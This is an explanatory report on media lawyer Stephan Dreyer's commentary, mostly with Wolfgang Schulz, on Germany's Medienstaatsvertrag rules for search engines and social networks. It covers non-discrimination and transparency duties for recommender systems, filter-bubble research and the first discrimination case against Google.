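# Stephan Dreyer on platform regulation, recommender systems and algorithmic intermediaries

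## Who Dreyer is and why Germany regulates the selection of content

Stephan Dreyer is a German media lawyer at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in Hamburg. Since 2018 he has commented, mostly with the media-law professor Wolfgang Schulz, on Germany's rules for search engines, social networks and other services that select and rank other people's content. These services use software to decide which news reports, posts and videos a person sees first. German constitutional law requires legislators to keep the formation of opinion free and forbids the state to steer what the media publish. A rule on ranking therefore has to protect diversity of opinion without letting the government control the ranking.

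The main German rules are in the Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV), a treaty among the federal states that has regulated broadcasting and online media since November 2020. Under the treaty, search engines and social networks are "media intermediaries", services that select and present other people's content, including journalism, without combining it into one overall offering.

### Dreyer's work

Stephan Dreyer studied law in Hamburg and has worked at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (HBI) since 2002, according to the institute's profile page, *Dr. Stephan Dreyer*. He and Claudia Lampert head a research group on growing up in digital media environments. Much of his work concerns the protection of minors, including his 2018 dissertation on legal decisions under uncertainty. It examines what legislators, supervisory authorities and self-regulatory bodies may do when nobody knows how harmful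 a given kind of content is, and how each body's discretion shapes the way it handles that uncertainty.

Ranking raises the same difficulty, since lawmakers must set rules before anyone can say how much a ranking changes what people think. Dreyer also studies how far duties to inform and disclose can work as tools of regulation, and where they fail. This research bears directly on the MStV, which relies heavily on such duties.

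He holds several offices in Germany's system of self-regulation. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research lists him as legal spokesperson of the complaints committee at the FSM, the online industry's youth-protection body, and as chair of the board of trustees at the FSF, its counterpart for television. He also chairs the appeals committee of the USK, which rates computer games. These posts give him experience inside the bodies that apply regulation, though none concerns the ranking of news.

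### How a service chooses and orders items

A search engine copies pages from the web into an index in advance, and when someone types a query, it retrieves the pages that match. A social network starts with recent posts from the accounts a user follows and usually adds posts from other accounts. Both end up with far more candidate items than they can show.

The software then evaluates signals for each candidate. *Recommender system* is the general name for software that selects and orders the items a user sees. *Die sind nicht ganz so schnell, die ganzen Algorithmen* (2023), a text on media education, describes two kinds of data these systems use: features of the content, such as how similar two texts are, and information or assumptions about the user, such as age, gender and general activity. Little is publicly known about exactly how the systems work, and they keep changing.

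A model uses these signals to estimate how relevant each item will be, which for a search engine mostly means how well a page answers the query, and for a feed means how likely the user is to click, share or keep watching. The company gives each predicted reaction a weight, and the software adds up the weighted predictions and ranks the items by score. The ranking is personalised because users with different histories get different predictions for the same item.

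An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A feed has three candidates for one user, and the service scores each by adding the probability of a click to five times the probability of a share.

| Item (all figures invented) | Click | Share | Score, share counts 5 | Score, share counts 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry comment on the city budget | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Football clip | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
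| Newspaper report on the city budget | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The angry comment ranks first when shares are weighted heavily, and the football clip ranks first when a share counts no more than a click. The newspaper report ranks last in both cases. For a second user who often reads local politics, the model might estimate the chance of a click on the report at 0.40. With shares weighted heavily, that raises the report's score to 0.50 and moves it to the top.

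Companies can also intervene in ways that don't depend on the user. Claudia Amsler, who writes about Instagram's recommendation algorithms, points out that firms such as Meta stress the role of user data but make their own design decisions about which posts are visible, such as Instagram's restriction of political content. In the invented feed, a rule that halves the score of every political post, whatever the user's history, would put the football clip first, with 0.35 against 0.225 for the comment.

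Search engines have begun to place an AI-written answer above their links. The software draws on a few sources and condenses them, so selection also happens inside the answer. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt* (Lewandowski, 2025) examines how this affects diversity of opinion. Lewandowski wrote it for the state media authorities, which enforce the MStV and are independent of government.

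### The constitutional duty to shape the media order

Article 5 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects everyone's right to speak and to inform themselves. It also guarantees the freedom of the press and of reporting by broadcasting and film, and bans censorship. The Federal Constitutional Court has read more into the article than the limit on state interference that its text alone seems to set.

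In 1961 the Court stopped a national television company that the federal government had set up. It held that the federal states are responsible for broadcasting law and the federation only for the transmission technology. It also held that neither the state nor any single social group may control broadcasting. Frequencies were scarce and stations were expensive, so a market with many competing voices, like that for newspapers, could not develop. The legislature therefore had to provide for diversity by law.

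In 1981, the Court held that the duty to legislate would remain even if frequencies were no longer scarce, a change that cable and satellite could bring about, because nobody could be sure that a free market would make broadcasting diverse. Under this reasoning, the duty can extend to online services only because it depends on the risk to the free formation of opinion, and scarce frequencies were just one cause of that risk.

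Lawyers call the result the duty to shape the media order (*Ausgestaltungsauftrag*). The legislature must write general rules on who may run which services and under what conditions, but it must not decide which reports people should see. Bodies outside the government enforce the rules.

Schulz and Dreyer (2018), in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder*, apply this doctrine to the first draft of the MStV. They derive the duty from Article 5 and extend it to every form of "broadcasting" in the constitutional sense, a concept they think changes with the media. When a new kind of service appears, legislators must examine whether the rules should cover it. Where theories and data are thin or contradictory, legislators may rely on their own assessment, but they must still reconcile the rights of providers and users. Schulz and Dreyer add that if a service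 obviously has no potential to influence opinion, the legislature has hardly any power to bring it under these rules, though it can still ban particular content such as hate speech.

Constitutional lawyers still debate how far the duty applies to intermediaries. Torben Klausa wrote a dissertation on this question, and its preface is dated September 2024.

### From cable networks to feeds

A cable network has room for a limited number of channels, and its operator can shut a broadcaster out of every connected household. German law therefore regulated how operators allocated channels and required them to treat broadcasters fairly. Schulz and Dreyer explain that these rules also covered the operators' access systems and on-screen menus, but expressly excluded platforms on the open internet unless they dominated their market. The 2018 draft kept the rules for cable and also covered internet services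 with video catalogues, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime. It created the category of media intermediary for search engines and social networks.

A search engine has ample storage, but its first screen holds about as many items as an early cable network had channels, and few people look much further. A cable operator chose among broadcasters, whereas an intermediary ranks journalism against everything else, from private posts to shop pages. Schulz and Dreyer argue that a rule which makes journalism easier to find will very probably make other content harder to find. In the invented feed above, the newspaper report can rise only if the comment or the football clip falls. Other content also helps people form opinions, yet the constitutional mandate to secure diversity does not cover it.

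The transfer left some of the draft's terms unclear. The draft distinguished a "media platform" from an intermediary by whether it combined content into an "overall offering", but never defined that term. Schulz and Dreyer could not see why a menu covering several platforms should count as an overall offering when the interface of an intermediary did not. They also doubted that the draft settled the status of smart-TV menus or voice assistants.

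Licensing suits online services even less well. A broadcaster on a scarce frequency needs a licence because its use of the frequency excludes others, whereas streaming from a bedroom does not. The 2018 draft still required a licence for online programmes but exempted small ones, including those that fewer than 5,000 people could technically receive at the same time, up from 500. Schulz and Dreyer replied that every common streaming service can serve more than 5,000 viewers, so the exemption would help almost nobody, and that they could find neither data nor a comprehensible reason for the number. They feared that amateurs who were unsure of their legal position would rather stay silent. They supported modernising the law and called its extension to new services "a courageous step", but they wanted each rule to be based on how a service actually affects the formation of opinion.

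### The 2019 report on artificial intelligence and intermediaries

Dreyer and Schulz wrote a report on how such services affect opinion for BAKOM, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, titled *Künstliche Intelligenz, Intermediäre und Öffentlichkeit* (2019; "Artificial intelligence, intermediaries and the public sphere"). BAKOM's own report of August 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Medien & Öffentlichkeit*, records their argument, citing specific pages.

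Dreyer and Schulz describe intermediaries as a bottleneck for access to available knowledge. Intermediaries select, prioritise, filter, aggregate and distribute information, and the outcome can be diverse and objective or one-sided and false. Dreyer and Schulz distinguish three kinds of actor that can influence public opinion. Mass media want to influence it and say so, and their audiences know it. Intermediaries generally signal that they only try to predict which information from others will interest a user at a given moment. Outsiders can exploit the selection process to push their own views, for instance with automated accounts known as social bots.

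An intermediary that pursues its own political or economic aims while claiming only to predict what interests the user may therefore be abusing its position. BAKOM gives the example of platforms that experiment with prompts to vote. This test is useful in blatant cases but less so for ordinary ranking, because there is no fixed "what interests the user" for a service to predict honestly or dishonestly. In the invented feed, the same predictions for the same user produced two different orders, depending only on how much a share counted.

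Intermediaries played a part in access to news for 41% of the people surveyed in Switzerland. One school of thought expects ranking by past behaviour to trap users in a "filter bubble" of similar content, while another expects wider access and more chance encounters with news. According to BAKOM, Dreyer and Schulz found that research pointed against a general filter bubble, and that effects depend on how a particular service designs its selection. BAKOM noted exceptions among people with populist or extreme views and among followers of conspiracy theories.

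There are reasons to be cautious about that finding too. The study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), which BAKOM presents as a representative survey that showed a broadening effect, was an analysis of American users' activity by researchers at Facebook. It found that ranking slightly reduced the amount of opposing political content, though the users' own choices reduced it more. The studies in the Swiss report also date from before short-video feeds filled mostly with strangers' posts became common. And in a July 2018 judgment on the fee that funds public broadcasting, the German Constitutional Court had warned of the danger that algorithms tailor content to people's inclinations and so reinforce the opinions they already hold. Under the doctrine that Schulz and Dreyer set out, legislators may act on a plausible danger before anyone has proved it. Weak evidence for filter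 bubbles is therefore more a reason for restraint in choosing rules than a reason to have none.

Dreyer and Schulz also give a reason for restraint that does not depend on the evidence. Intermediaries help people find information, meet others and take part in debates, and in many situations people could not exercise their communication rights without them. A clumsy rule can damage this. The two lawyers treated the question as one of the services' legal and social responsibility, and the German and Swiss governments drew different conclusions about it. The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019) called for a broad debate on legal and social rules for the changed media environment, and thought new legal duties to secure diversity possible. The German states were already drafting their own rules. In Switzerland, BAKOM preferred to record the theoretical risks, test them and only then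 decide whether a law was necessary. Switzerland is still preparing a law. According to BAKOM's *Digital intermediaries and communication platforms* (2026), the government plans to send parliament a bill by the end of June 2027, and the preliminary draft included requirements for recommender systems.

### The legal steps in Germany and the EU

- 2018: The states publish the first draft of the MStV in the summer. It includes transparency duties for intermediaries and a ban on discrimination against journalistic offerings. Schulz and Dreyer respond on 26 September.
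- 2019: In June the state media authorities receive an opinion on intermediaries and diversity from Dörr (2019), in *Die regulatorische Relevanz der Organisation massenhafter Individualkommunikation*. The states publish a second draft in July.
- 2020: The heads of the state governments sign the MStV in April, and it takes effect on 7 November.
- 2022: The EU adopts the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on online services with extra duties for the largest platforms and search engines.
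- 2025 and 2026: The states debate a reform of the MStV. Busch and Oster (2026), in *Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt*, advise the state media authorities on the responsibility of intermediaries. Dreyer comments on the second part of the reform with Schulz, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Matthias C. Kettemann and Tobias Mast.

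## 2018 and 2019: the objections to a general non-discrimination rule

Dreyer and Schulz opposed the ban on discrimination in the first draft of the MStV. The ban, in § 53e, applied to media intermediaries that potentially had a particularly strong influence on whether people noticed journalistic-editorial content. They could not unfairly hinder such content or treat it differently without an objective reason. A service discriminated if it departed "consciously and purposefully" from its own published selection rules, in favour of or against particular content. § 53d required it to publish those rules in plain language, including its main criteria, their weighting and how its algorithms worked. Services with fewer than one million users a month in Germany were exempt.

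Suppose the service in the invented feed above has announced that a share counts five times as much as a click. It breaks the rule if a manager who dislikes one newspaper's reporting has that paper's scores halved, but not if it publishes a criterion that halves every newspaper's score, because it is then following its published criteria. Digitale Gesellschaft (2018), a Berlin digital-rights association that supported the ban, gave the extreme example of a social network for nationalist topics that publishes "no foreigners" as a selection criterion. As long as the network applied the criterion consistently, it would not be discriminating under the draft.

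Schulz and Dreyer set out their objections in September 2018. The states' second draft, from July 2019, left the rules for intermediaries largely unchanged but added a penalty for discrimination. The institute's reply of 9 August 2019, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum zweiten Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder vom Juli 2019*, repeats most of the earlier objections and sharpens some. Dreyer and Schulz signed it, though the cover also names their colleagues Sascha Hölig and Uwe Hasebrink.

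### One category and one threshold for very different services

The first draft put search engines, social networks, app stores, portals for users' own content, blogging portals and news aggregators in one category. Schulz and Dreyer object that these services select content for different reasons. Someone who asks for news from a region needs different results than someone researching hippopotamus parasites, and a search engine uses many earlier queries to work out how broad the results should be. A social network has to sort messages from friends, relatives and colleagues, including the newspaper articles they pass on. "Intermediary" had been a useful umbrella term in policy debates because people could break it down as needed, but as a legal category it stopped the states from writing separate duties for each kind of service.

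Two advocates of the ban wanted an even broader category. In *Intermediäre*, a legal opinion for the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, Paal (2018) proposed covering every online service that selects content relevant to forming opinions, so that the law would also apply to new kinds of service. Dörr would have dropped the condition that an intermediary must carry journalism, because tweets influence opinion without any editorial work. Yet Digitale Gesellschaft could not tell whether Wikipedia, which is above the user threshold, was an intermediary, a media platform or neither, and this supports the complaint about vagueness. A vague category does little harm when the only duty is to name a contact, but a service that faces a penalty needs to know beforehand whether the ban applies to it.

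Schulz and Dreyer accepted that small services should be exempt, but they saw no empirical basis for a threshold of one million users. They could not see why a service specialising in content with a particular political slant, with just under a million users, should have less potential influence than a general search engine with just over a million. In 2018 they suggested considering market share or even market dominance, and in the 2019 statement, share of use.

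The comparison shows a flaw in counting users, but measuring user share would have the same flaw. Two services with almost the same number of users have roughly the same share, so the slanted one would still escape the ban. Only a measure of time spent, or of influence on a particular group, could separate them. Paal preferred user numbers and warned, in discussing media concentration law, that authorities would have to weight user shares as well as determine them. Dörr considered the one-million threshold sufficient and wanted to delete the further condition of particularly strong influence, because he feared it might leave Google as the only search engine bound by the ban.

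### Oman, travel firms and personalised results

Schulz and Dreyer use the example of Oman to show how protecting journalism can push out other content. If a search engine had to include various media sources on current events there, travel firms specialising in the country might no longer appear on the first page of results.

Suppose that page has ten places, and the search engine gives four to travel firms, two to news reports and four to maps and reference works. If the law required five news reports, three other entries would have to go. If the search engine kept the maps and reference works, only one travel firm would remain. The other three could not invoke the ban, because it protected only journalism. In 2019 Dreyer and Schulz added that the new penalty gave services a further incentive to disadvantage other content, since demoting a newspaper, unlike demoting a travel firm, could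 cost them money.

The example fits a duty to include media sources better than it fits the draft, which imposed no such duty on intermediaries. A service that had deliberately demoted a newspaper would only have had to restore it to the position its own rules gave it. Travel firms would rank lower mainly if services favoured journalism as a precaution. Dörr would have removed the limit to journalistic content, so that travel firms could invoke the ban too. That change answers the complaint about unequal protection, but it would also let far more providers dispute their ranking.

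Schulz and Dreyer also object that users generally don't want neutral output, because they expect a service to respond to their own need for information. They therefore see personalisation as an expression of users' freedom of information, and argue that the draft took no systematic account of it. Paal is more worried that personalisation narrows what people see, but agrees that a neutral ranking is neither possible nor desirable. He asks for an objective reason for each difference in treatment, and cites an article by Schulz in support of "neutralising" such differences. Relevance could be a valid reason, but payment for a better place usually could not. On this reading, a service could still personalise its results, so the objection applies only to strict neutrality, which Paal did not demand.

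Dreyer and Schulz also wanted an exception for services that change a ranking to obey another law. German or European law might, for example, entitle press publishers to payment for the use of their texts. A search engine that left out a publisher's texts to avoid the charge could then face a complaint of discrimination, and the non-discrimination rule would in effect force it to buy a licence.

### A plain-language notice as a legal test

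The draft intended the published selection rules both to inform ordinary users and to serve as the standard by which an authority would decide whether a service had discriminated. Schulz and Dreyer doubted that one text could do both. A notice might state that a feed favours recent posts from accounts the user often interacts with. If a newspaper's articles then dropped from third to ninth place, an authority could not tell from this notice whether the service had broken its rules, because many different rankings would fit that description.

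A more precise notice would bring other difficulties, because exact weights are hard to state for complex systems and companies may have a legitimate interest in keeping them secret. Dreyer and Schulz cite a 2014 Federal Court of Justice judgment that allowed the credit agency Schufa to withhold its scoring formula.

Digitale Gesellschaft conceded that even computer scientists did not know how to meet the requirement sensibly. It noted that Google could simply reuse the Wikipedia article on PageRank, Google's method of rating pages by the links that point to them. The association still supported the requirement because it would push companies, researchers and authorities to work out what information helps users. That is a good argument for publishing a notice, but the notice would still not be precise enough to decide a case.

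Dörr had a different objection to the wording. He argued that an algorithm does not act consciously or purposefully, so the law should drop both words and use objective criteria. The ban applied to companies, though, and the people who set an algorithm's weights can act purposefully. Still, without the two words, an authority would no longer have to establish what those people intended. The states dropped both words from the enacted § 94.

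### Who decides what the right selection is

Schulz and Dreyer call their last objection more fundamental. An authority can objectively check for discrimination in access to a physical network by seeing whether the operator carries a channel and comparing the fees it charges. A ranking has no such baseline, because any order treats items unequally. Anyone who thinks a newspaper is ranked too low must already have an idea of where it belongs, and so of what a "right" selection would be.

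Dreyer and Schulz argue that the constitution bars the state from supplying that idea. Society must decide how to conduct its debates, and the rule that broadcasting must be free of state control keeps the state out of that decision. They thought the ban could lead to media being regulated by political conviction. Without openly censoring anyone, a future government could press for an interpretation of "objective reason" under which a search engine had to justify ranking a critical newspaper above a friendly one. In 2018 they placed this danger in a hypothetical future, and in 2019 in a conceivable one where political power was distributed differently. In 2019 they also added explicit constitutional doubts about the effects on users' freedom of information, the freedom of expression of people who offer non-media content, and intermediaries' freedom to communicate and do business.

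Paal accepts that cable networks and intermediaries differ, but sees scarcity online too, because users can take in only so much. This explains why ranking should matter in law, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement. An authority can count the channels on a cable, but it cannot tell from a search page how much attention each newspaper deserves.

His point about private power is harder to answer. Choosing ranking criteria is always a value judgment, and at present companies make it. Google handled well over 90 per cent of search queries, according to Paal, and companies have an incentive to favour their own content. Dörr adds that intermediaries can use their services to campaign for their own interests, and cites the dispute over European copyright reform. So if the state stays out, a few companies, rather than society as a whole, make many of these judgments.

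Dreyer and Schulz put more trust in users' ability to switch. They considered online services relatively easy to replace, unlike the menu of a smart TV, which a viewer can hardly replace without buying a new device. They accepted that discrimination in such a menu could matter under broadcasting law. Digitale Gesellschaft replied that network effects tie people to a service even when alternatives are easy to reach. It argued that where people demonstrably get their information from only one intermediary, that service must itself offer a plurality of views. Google's market share suggests that people don't necessarily use the alternatives they have.

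The draft's definition of discrimination also partly weakens the objection. To find that a service has departed from its own rules, an authority needs to know those rules and how the service applied them, but it doesn't need a theory of the ideal news feed. However, the definition leaves the gap that Digitale Gesellschaft identified, because a service can publish a bad rule and follow it. To close that gap, an authority would have to judge the rule itself, which again raises the question of what the right selection is.

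Much therefore depends on which reasons a law forbids. An authority can investigate whether a company took money for better placement or whether a manager ordered a critic's demotion without ranking newspapers by merit, because these are questions of fact. The warning by Dreyer and Schulz is convincing when the authority must instead judge whether a relevance criterion gives journalism too little weight. The state media authorities' independence from government reduces the danger, but parliaments could change the laws under which these authorities work.

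### The evidence on filter bubbles

In 2018 Schulz and Dreyer cited three studies as evidence that filter bubbles and echo chambers might not exist for large parts of the population. One of them, by Haim, Graefe and Brosius, tested Google News with artificial user profiles and found only small effects of personalisation. In 2019 Dreyer and Schulz wrote that researchers had so far barely demonstrated filter bubbles and that search engines personalised less than people had assumed.

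Cornils and Liesem reached a similar view of the evidence in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrages der Rundfunkkommission der Länder*, writing that communication research had not been able to confirm the suspected links between intermediaries and a fragmented or polarised society. The two law professors regarded diversity rules as a precaution under uncertainty, which the constitution permits but hardly requires, and urged restraint. They judged the draft as a whole more favourably, and thought much of it showed this restraint. Dreyer and Schulz cite a 2019 article by Cornils for their doubts about applying the tools of network regulation to online services and about using a plain-language notice as a test.

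Supporters of the ban argued for it without claiming that the science was settled. Digitale Gesellschaft said the research was inconclusive but the dangers were evident enough to act on. Paal cited a 2016 survey in which about 57 per cent of German internet users got information through at least one intermediary every day. That figure measures how many people the services reach, but provides little evidence of how ranking affects their opinions.

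Research from 2025 largely supports the caution about filter bubbles. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2025) and found that the results depended heavily on method. Analyses of who connects with whom online often found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people read and watch tended not to. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a YouTube-like site. They steered people towards balanced or slanted videos and found only limited effects on political attitudes. The exposure was short, so the experiments cannot rule out effects that build up over years.

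Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya point to a different danger in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In a field experiment, they randomly assigned American X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current issues, though their party identification and their hostility towards the other side did not change significantly. The algorithm promoted conservative content and showed fewer posts from traditional media.

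The finding comes from one platform in one country, but it matters for the German debate. A ranking can influence opinions without putting anyone in a filter bubble, and it can demote journalism for all users. The 2018 definition would have covered such a demotion only if the company had deliberately departed from its published criteria.

### What Dreyer and Schulz supported

The two lawyers supported some regulation of intermediaries. *Courageous Step, Further Discussions Necessary*, the Hans-Bredow-Institut's English summary of the 2018 statement, says that general bans on discrimination "range from demanding to problematic" but lists transparency requirements among the helpful approaches. Schulz and Dreyer supported publishing the selection criteria, as far as anyone can still explain a system built on neural networks. They also backed requiring services to name an agent in Germany who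 can receive legal documents, because an authority needs someone to address when a service breaks the law. They approved of stricter duties for services with more potential influence on opinion.

Dreyer and Schulz also called for a reform of media concentration law, which is meant to stop any one company from dominating public opinion. The law at the time was built around television, and restrictive court decisions had left it largely ineffective. Its threshold was a 30 per cent audience share, while commercial television channels had shares below 10 per cent by the measure Digitale Gesellschaft cites. Dreyer and Schulz found it inconsistent to regulate intermediaries because of their influence but leave them out of the law that limits influence. They warned that doing nothing despite signs of danger could fall short of the constitutional duty to shape the media order.

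Dörr agreed and proposed judging each company by the reach, topicality and persuasive force of everything it offers. Paal considered the rules for cable and similar platforms a better model, because intermediaries affect access to content before anyone consumes it. Concentration law is less exposed to the objection about the right selection, because an authority can assess a company's influence without deciding which newspaper belongs at the top of a page. The authority would still have to compare a search engine's influence with a television channel's, and the states had no agreed method for doing this.

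## 2020 to 2025: transparency and supervision under the Medienstaatsvertrag

The enacted MStV kept both the transparency duty and the non-discrimination rule. The states left many details to implementing rules that the state media authorities had to write. In June 2020 the authorities opened a consultation with a questionnaire, die medienanstalten's *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären* (2020), and asked respondents to avoid general remarks on media policy where possible. Dreyer and Schulz replied on 20 August. Some of their answers go well beyond the questions because, they explain, the states had again changed the treaty's text significantly without consulting on the final version.

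### The rules in §§ 91 to 94

§ 91 keeps the exemption for intermediaries with fewer than one million users a month in Germany, averaged over six months. It also exempts intermediaries that specialise in goods, services, or private and family matters. Under § 95, even exempt intermediaries must give the authorities information and documents on request. The rules also apply to an intermediary built into another company's service, but the states gave no example of one. Dreyer and Schulz suggested a search engine preinstalled on a smart TV, and suspected that the legislators weren't sure what they had meant.

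§ 92 requires providers to name an agent in Germany, a duty Dreyer and Schulz had supported. Under § 93, providers must publish the criteria that determine whether content gets onto the service and stays there. As in the 2018 draft, they must also publish, in plain language, the central criteria for aggregating, selecting and presenting content, how these are weighted and how the algorithms work. This information must be easy for users to notice, directly accessible and always available. Providers must announce changes without delay. Social networks must also ensure that automated posts are labelled.

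In their official reasoning, the states describe the notice as an explanation for the average user and name the user's location and language as possible criteria. Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets, the algorithm or details that would help outsiders manipulate search results. They only have to announce changes that have a noticeable effect.

§ 94 applies to intermediaries with a particularly high influence on the visibility of journalistic-editorial content. They discriminate if, without an objective reason, they systematically depart from the criteria that § 93 requires them to publish, in favour of or against a particular offering. They also discriminate if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder offerings, directly or indirectly.

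The ban on unfair criteria closes a gap in the 2018 draft, which let a service use an unfair criterion as long as it published and followed it. If the invented feed had a published criterion that halved every newspaper's score, an authority could now examine whether that criterion was unfair. The states also accept compliance with another law as an objective reason for departing from published criteria, as Dreyer and Schulz had requested in 2019. Spam protection and technical limits, such as pages that a phone cannot display, can also count as objective reasons.

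Only an affected provider of journalistic-editorial content can complain, so a reader who suspects that a feed is hiding a newspaper has no right to start proceedings. An authority may act on its own initiative only in obvious cases, because the states wanted to prevent continuous monitoring.

Dreyer and Schulz also concluded from the word "unfairly" that intermediaries may use criteria that discriminate, as long as the effect is not unfair. To decide whether it is, an authority has to weigh the newspaper's interests against the intermediary's freedom to set its own criteria and the users' interest in results that their chosen service considers relevant. They thought an authority could do this only case by case, so implementing rules could hardly settle the question in advance.

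### One notice for two readers

Dreyer and Schulz considered the transparency duty appropriate in principle, but doubted that one notice could both inform users and serve as the standard in a discrimination case. Users need a simple text that helps them think critically about what they see, but supervisors need technical depth, and each simplification makes the supervisors' check less exact. Dreyer and Schulz therefore wanted the implementing rules to set different standards for the two purposes.

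A notice that suits users may still achieve little. It must be available, and users must see it, understand it and relate it to their own values. Only those who then decide it matters to them may change their behaviour. Suppose 100 of a feed's 1,000 users open the notice, half of them understand it, and one in five of those consider it relevant. Ten people might then use the feed differently.

Every additional criterion makes the notice harder to absorb. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and the EU's rules on how platforms treat business customers, require similar explanations for different purposes. Dreyer and Schulz feared that companies would publish several almost identical documents and that users would not know which one was meant for them.

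For these reasons they preferred to describe the service's aims and group the signals that serve each one. A large service evaluates several hundred signals, and explaining each would be repetitive because many overlap or serve the same assumption about what should rank high. Which signals are central can also depend on the query, such as whether someone is searching for a political topic or a concert date. Most people would probably learn more from "We favour posts that start conversations, which we predict from shares, comments and replies" than from a list of 300 items. § 93 does not require companies to explain why they chose a particular design, though Dreyer and Schulz thought such reasons would help users, for instance where advertising pays for the service.

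Their proposal is convincing for users, but it makes supervision even harder. Almost any ranking is compatible with the aim of starting conversations, so a supervisor could hardly use that sentence to show a departure from the criteria. § 93 also expressly requires intermediaries to disclose how the criteria are weighted. A short public notice would work better if the authorities used their right to documents under § 95 to obtain the detailed criteria.

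### Why a past ranking is hard to reconstruct

Dreyer and Schulz rejected the idea of a single algorithm that a company changes occasionally and can then explain to everyone. Large services change how they select content several times a day. They also run A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions at the same time to compare the results.

Suppose a newspaper complains on Friday about its position in the invented feed on Monday. On Monday, the company was testing two versions of the feed on different groups of users. One version counted a share five times as much as a click and showed the angry comment at the top, while the other counted both equally and showed the football clip there. Nobody had singled out any item, and by Wednesday the company had replaced both versions. To examine the complaint, the authority would need to know which version applied to the newspaper's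 articles, for which users and when. Dreyer and Schulz considered such a check practically impossible. That is plausible if the authority sees only the current service, but less so if the company has kept dated records of its versions and test groups and has to hand them over.

In their official reasoning, the states wrote that a service discriminates if it deliberately over- or under-represents certain journalistic offerings, for example because of their political orientation. Dreyer and Schulz also objected to this definition, repeating that no standard exists for the right selection, and gave the example of a search engine that takes journalistic quality into account.

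Suppose a search engine lists 20 newspapers and ranks them higher if they name their authors and publish corrections. Fourteen papers do badly on both criteria and drop off the first page. Journalism as a whole has lost visibility and most papers are "under-represented", but the search engine has applied the same criteria to all of them and has not discriminated against any particular provider.

The example shows that unequal visibility proves nothing by itself, but some quality criteria can still be challenged. The ban on unfair criteria protects "offerings" in general and doesn't require harm to one particular offering. If the search engine measured quality by the size of the newsroom, nearly all local papers would drop in the rankings, and an authority could reasonably ask whether that was fair.

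Dreyer and Schulz thought it more realistic to take samples and check whether they refute the published criteria. A few dozen recorded feeds can disprove a service's claim that it shows posts in chronological order, but hardly any sample can disprove a claim that it shows what is most relevant to each user. The way a company words its criteria thus affects how easily they can be tested. The company could also justify a departure from them by citing the information needs of the users for whom it personalises the results.

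The states had partly anticipated this problem. Under their reasoning, the authority judges a company by the criteria it must publish, even if it has published fewer, so the company gains nothing by leaving one out. But the authority first has to discover the missing criterion and show that it is central.

### How outsiders can test a ranking

In 2020 Dreyer and Schulz judged that methods for comparing algorithmic selection were still at an early stage. For search engines, researchers have software send the same queries from many places and record the results, so they can measure how much the lists differ. This method doesn't work for a feed that depends on whom a user knows and follows.

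For such feeds, researchers create profiles that imitate people of a certain age, with certain interests or political views, though these only roughly simulate real use. Researchers can also use interviews and media diaries, which start from what actual users do and see. To detect changes in a ranking, they have to repeat any of these surveys in several waves.

Researchers then try to reverse engineer the selection by inferring the patterns and variables behind it from the recorded content. Dreyer and Schulz saw limits to both collecting the data and drawing conclusions from them when systems are highly complex. In the newspaper example, researchers might see from the recorded results that local papers rank low but be unable to tell whether the cause was newsroom size, few clicks or slow websites.

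Supervisors also need data to determine whether a service reaches the threshold of a million users. Die medienanstalten asked how to establish this reliably. One technical option is a tracking pixel, an invisible image that contacts a server whenever someone opens a page. Dreyer and Schulz strongly advised against an official pixel, because it would in theory let the state monitor what people do on these services and would amount to storing usage data as a precaution. The companies have the best figures, but they have an interest in the result. Surveys avoid both problems but are less reliable for specialised or regional services, which are the most likely to be near the threshold.

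### The first discrimination cases

The authorities have since issued their implementing rules, known as the MI-Satzung. Müller-Terpitz's (2025) legal opinion for the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, *(Un-)Level Playing Field im Medienbereich*, cites a provision that defines diversity of opinion as a range of both offerings and providers. That definition gives an authority no measure for judging a ranking. Dreyer and Schulz had advised the authorities to keep the rules abstract, make them more specific through individual cases and review them critically.

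From 10 November 2020, under an agreement with the Federal Ministry of Health, Google gave priority in its German search results to content from the ministry's portal, gesund.bund.de. On 17 December, the media authority of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein (MA HSH) opened proceedings against Google, the first case under the Medienstaatsvertrag (Etteldorf 2021, *State media authority initiates proceedings against Google for possible breach*). It acted on its own initiative, and the publisher of the health magazine *Apotheken Umschau* also complained.

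On 15 June 2021 the authorities' joint commission for licensing and supervision (ZAK) upheld both cases. According to its press release, *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021), the agreement had unfairly hindered other providers of journalism. The commission did not need to prohibit it because a competition ruling had already ended the cooperation. On 10 February 2021 the Munich regional court (LG München I) had held in *Unzulässigkeit von auf Google vorbehaltenen Infoboxen des Bundesgesundheitsministeriums* (2021) that permanently reserving information boxes for the ministry restricted competition.

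Thomas Fuchs, who headed MA HSH when the case began, explained in a lecture how Google's legitimate interest in developing its search engine was weighed against diversity of opinion and the funding of other health publications, such as netdoktor.de.

Dreyer and Schulz had expected court cases under § 94 to fail on the condition of "particularly high influence". They thought research on all media use might even show that intermediaries have no such influence on most people. Fuchs noted that nobody disputed that Google met the condition in this case. It may be more of an obstacle in a case against a smaller service. Dreyer and Schulz's doubts about proof remain largely untested, because the ministry's boxes were visible to everyone and the agreement was known, so the authority did not have to reconstruct a ranking.

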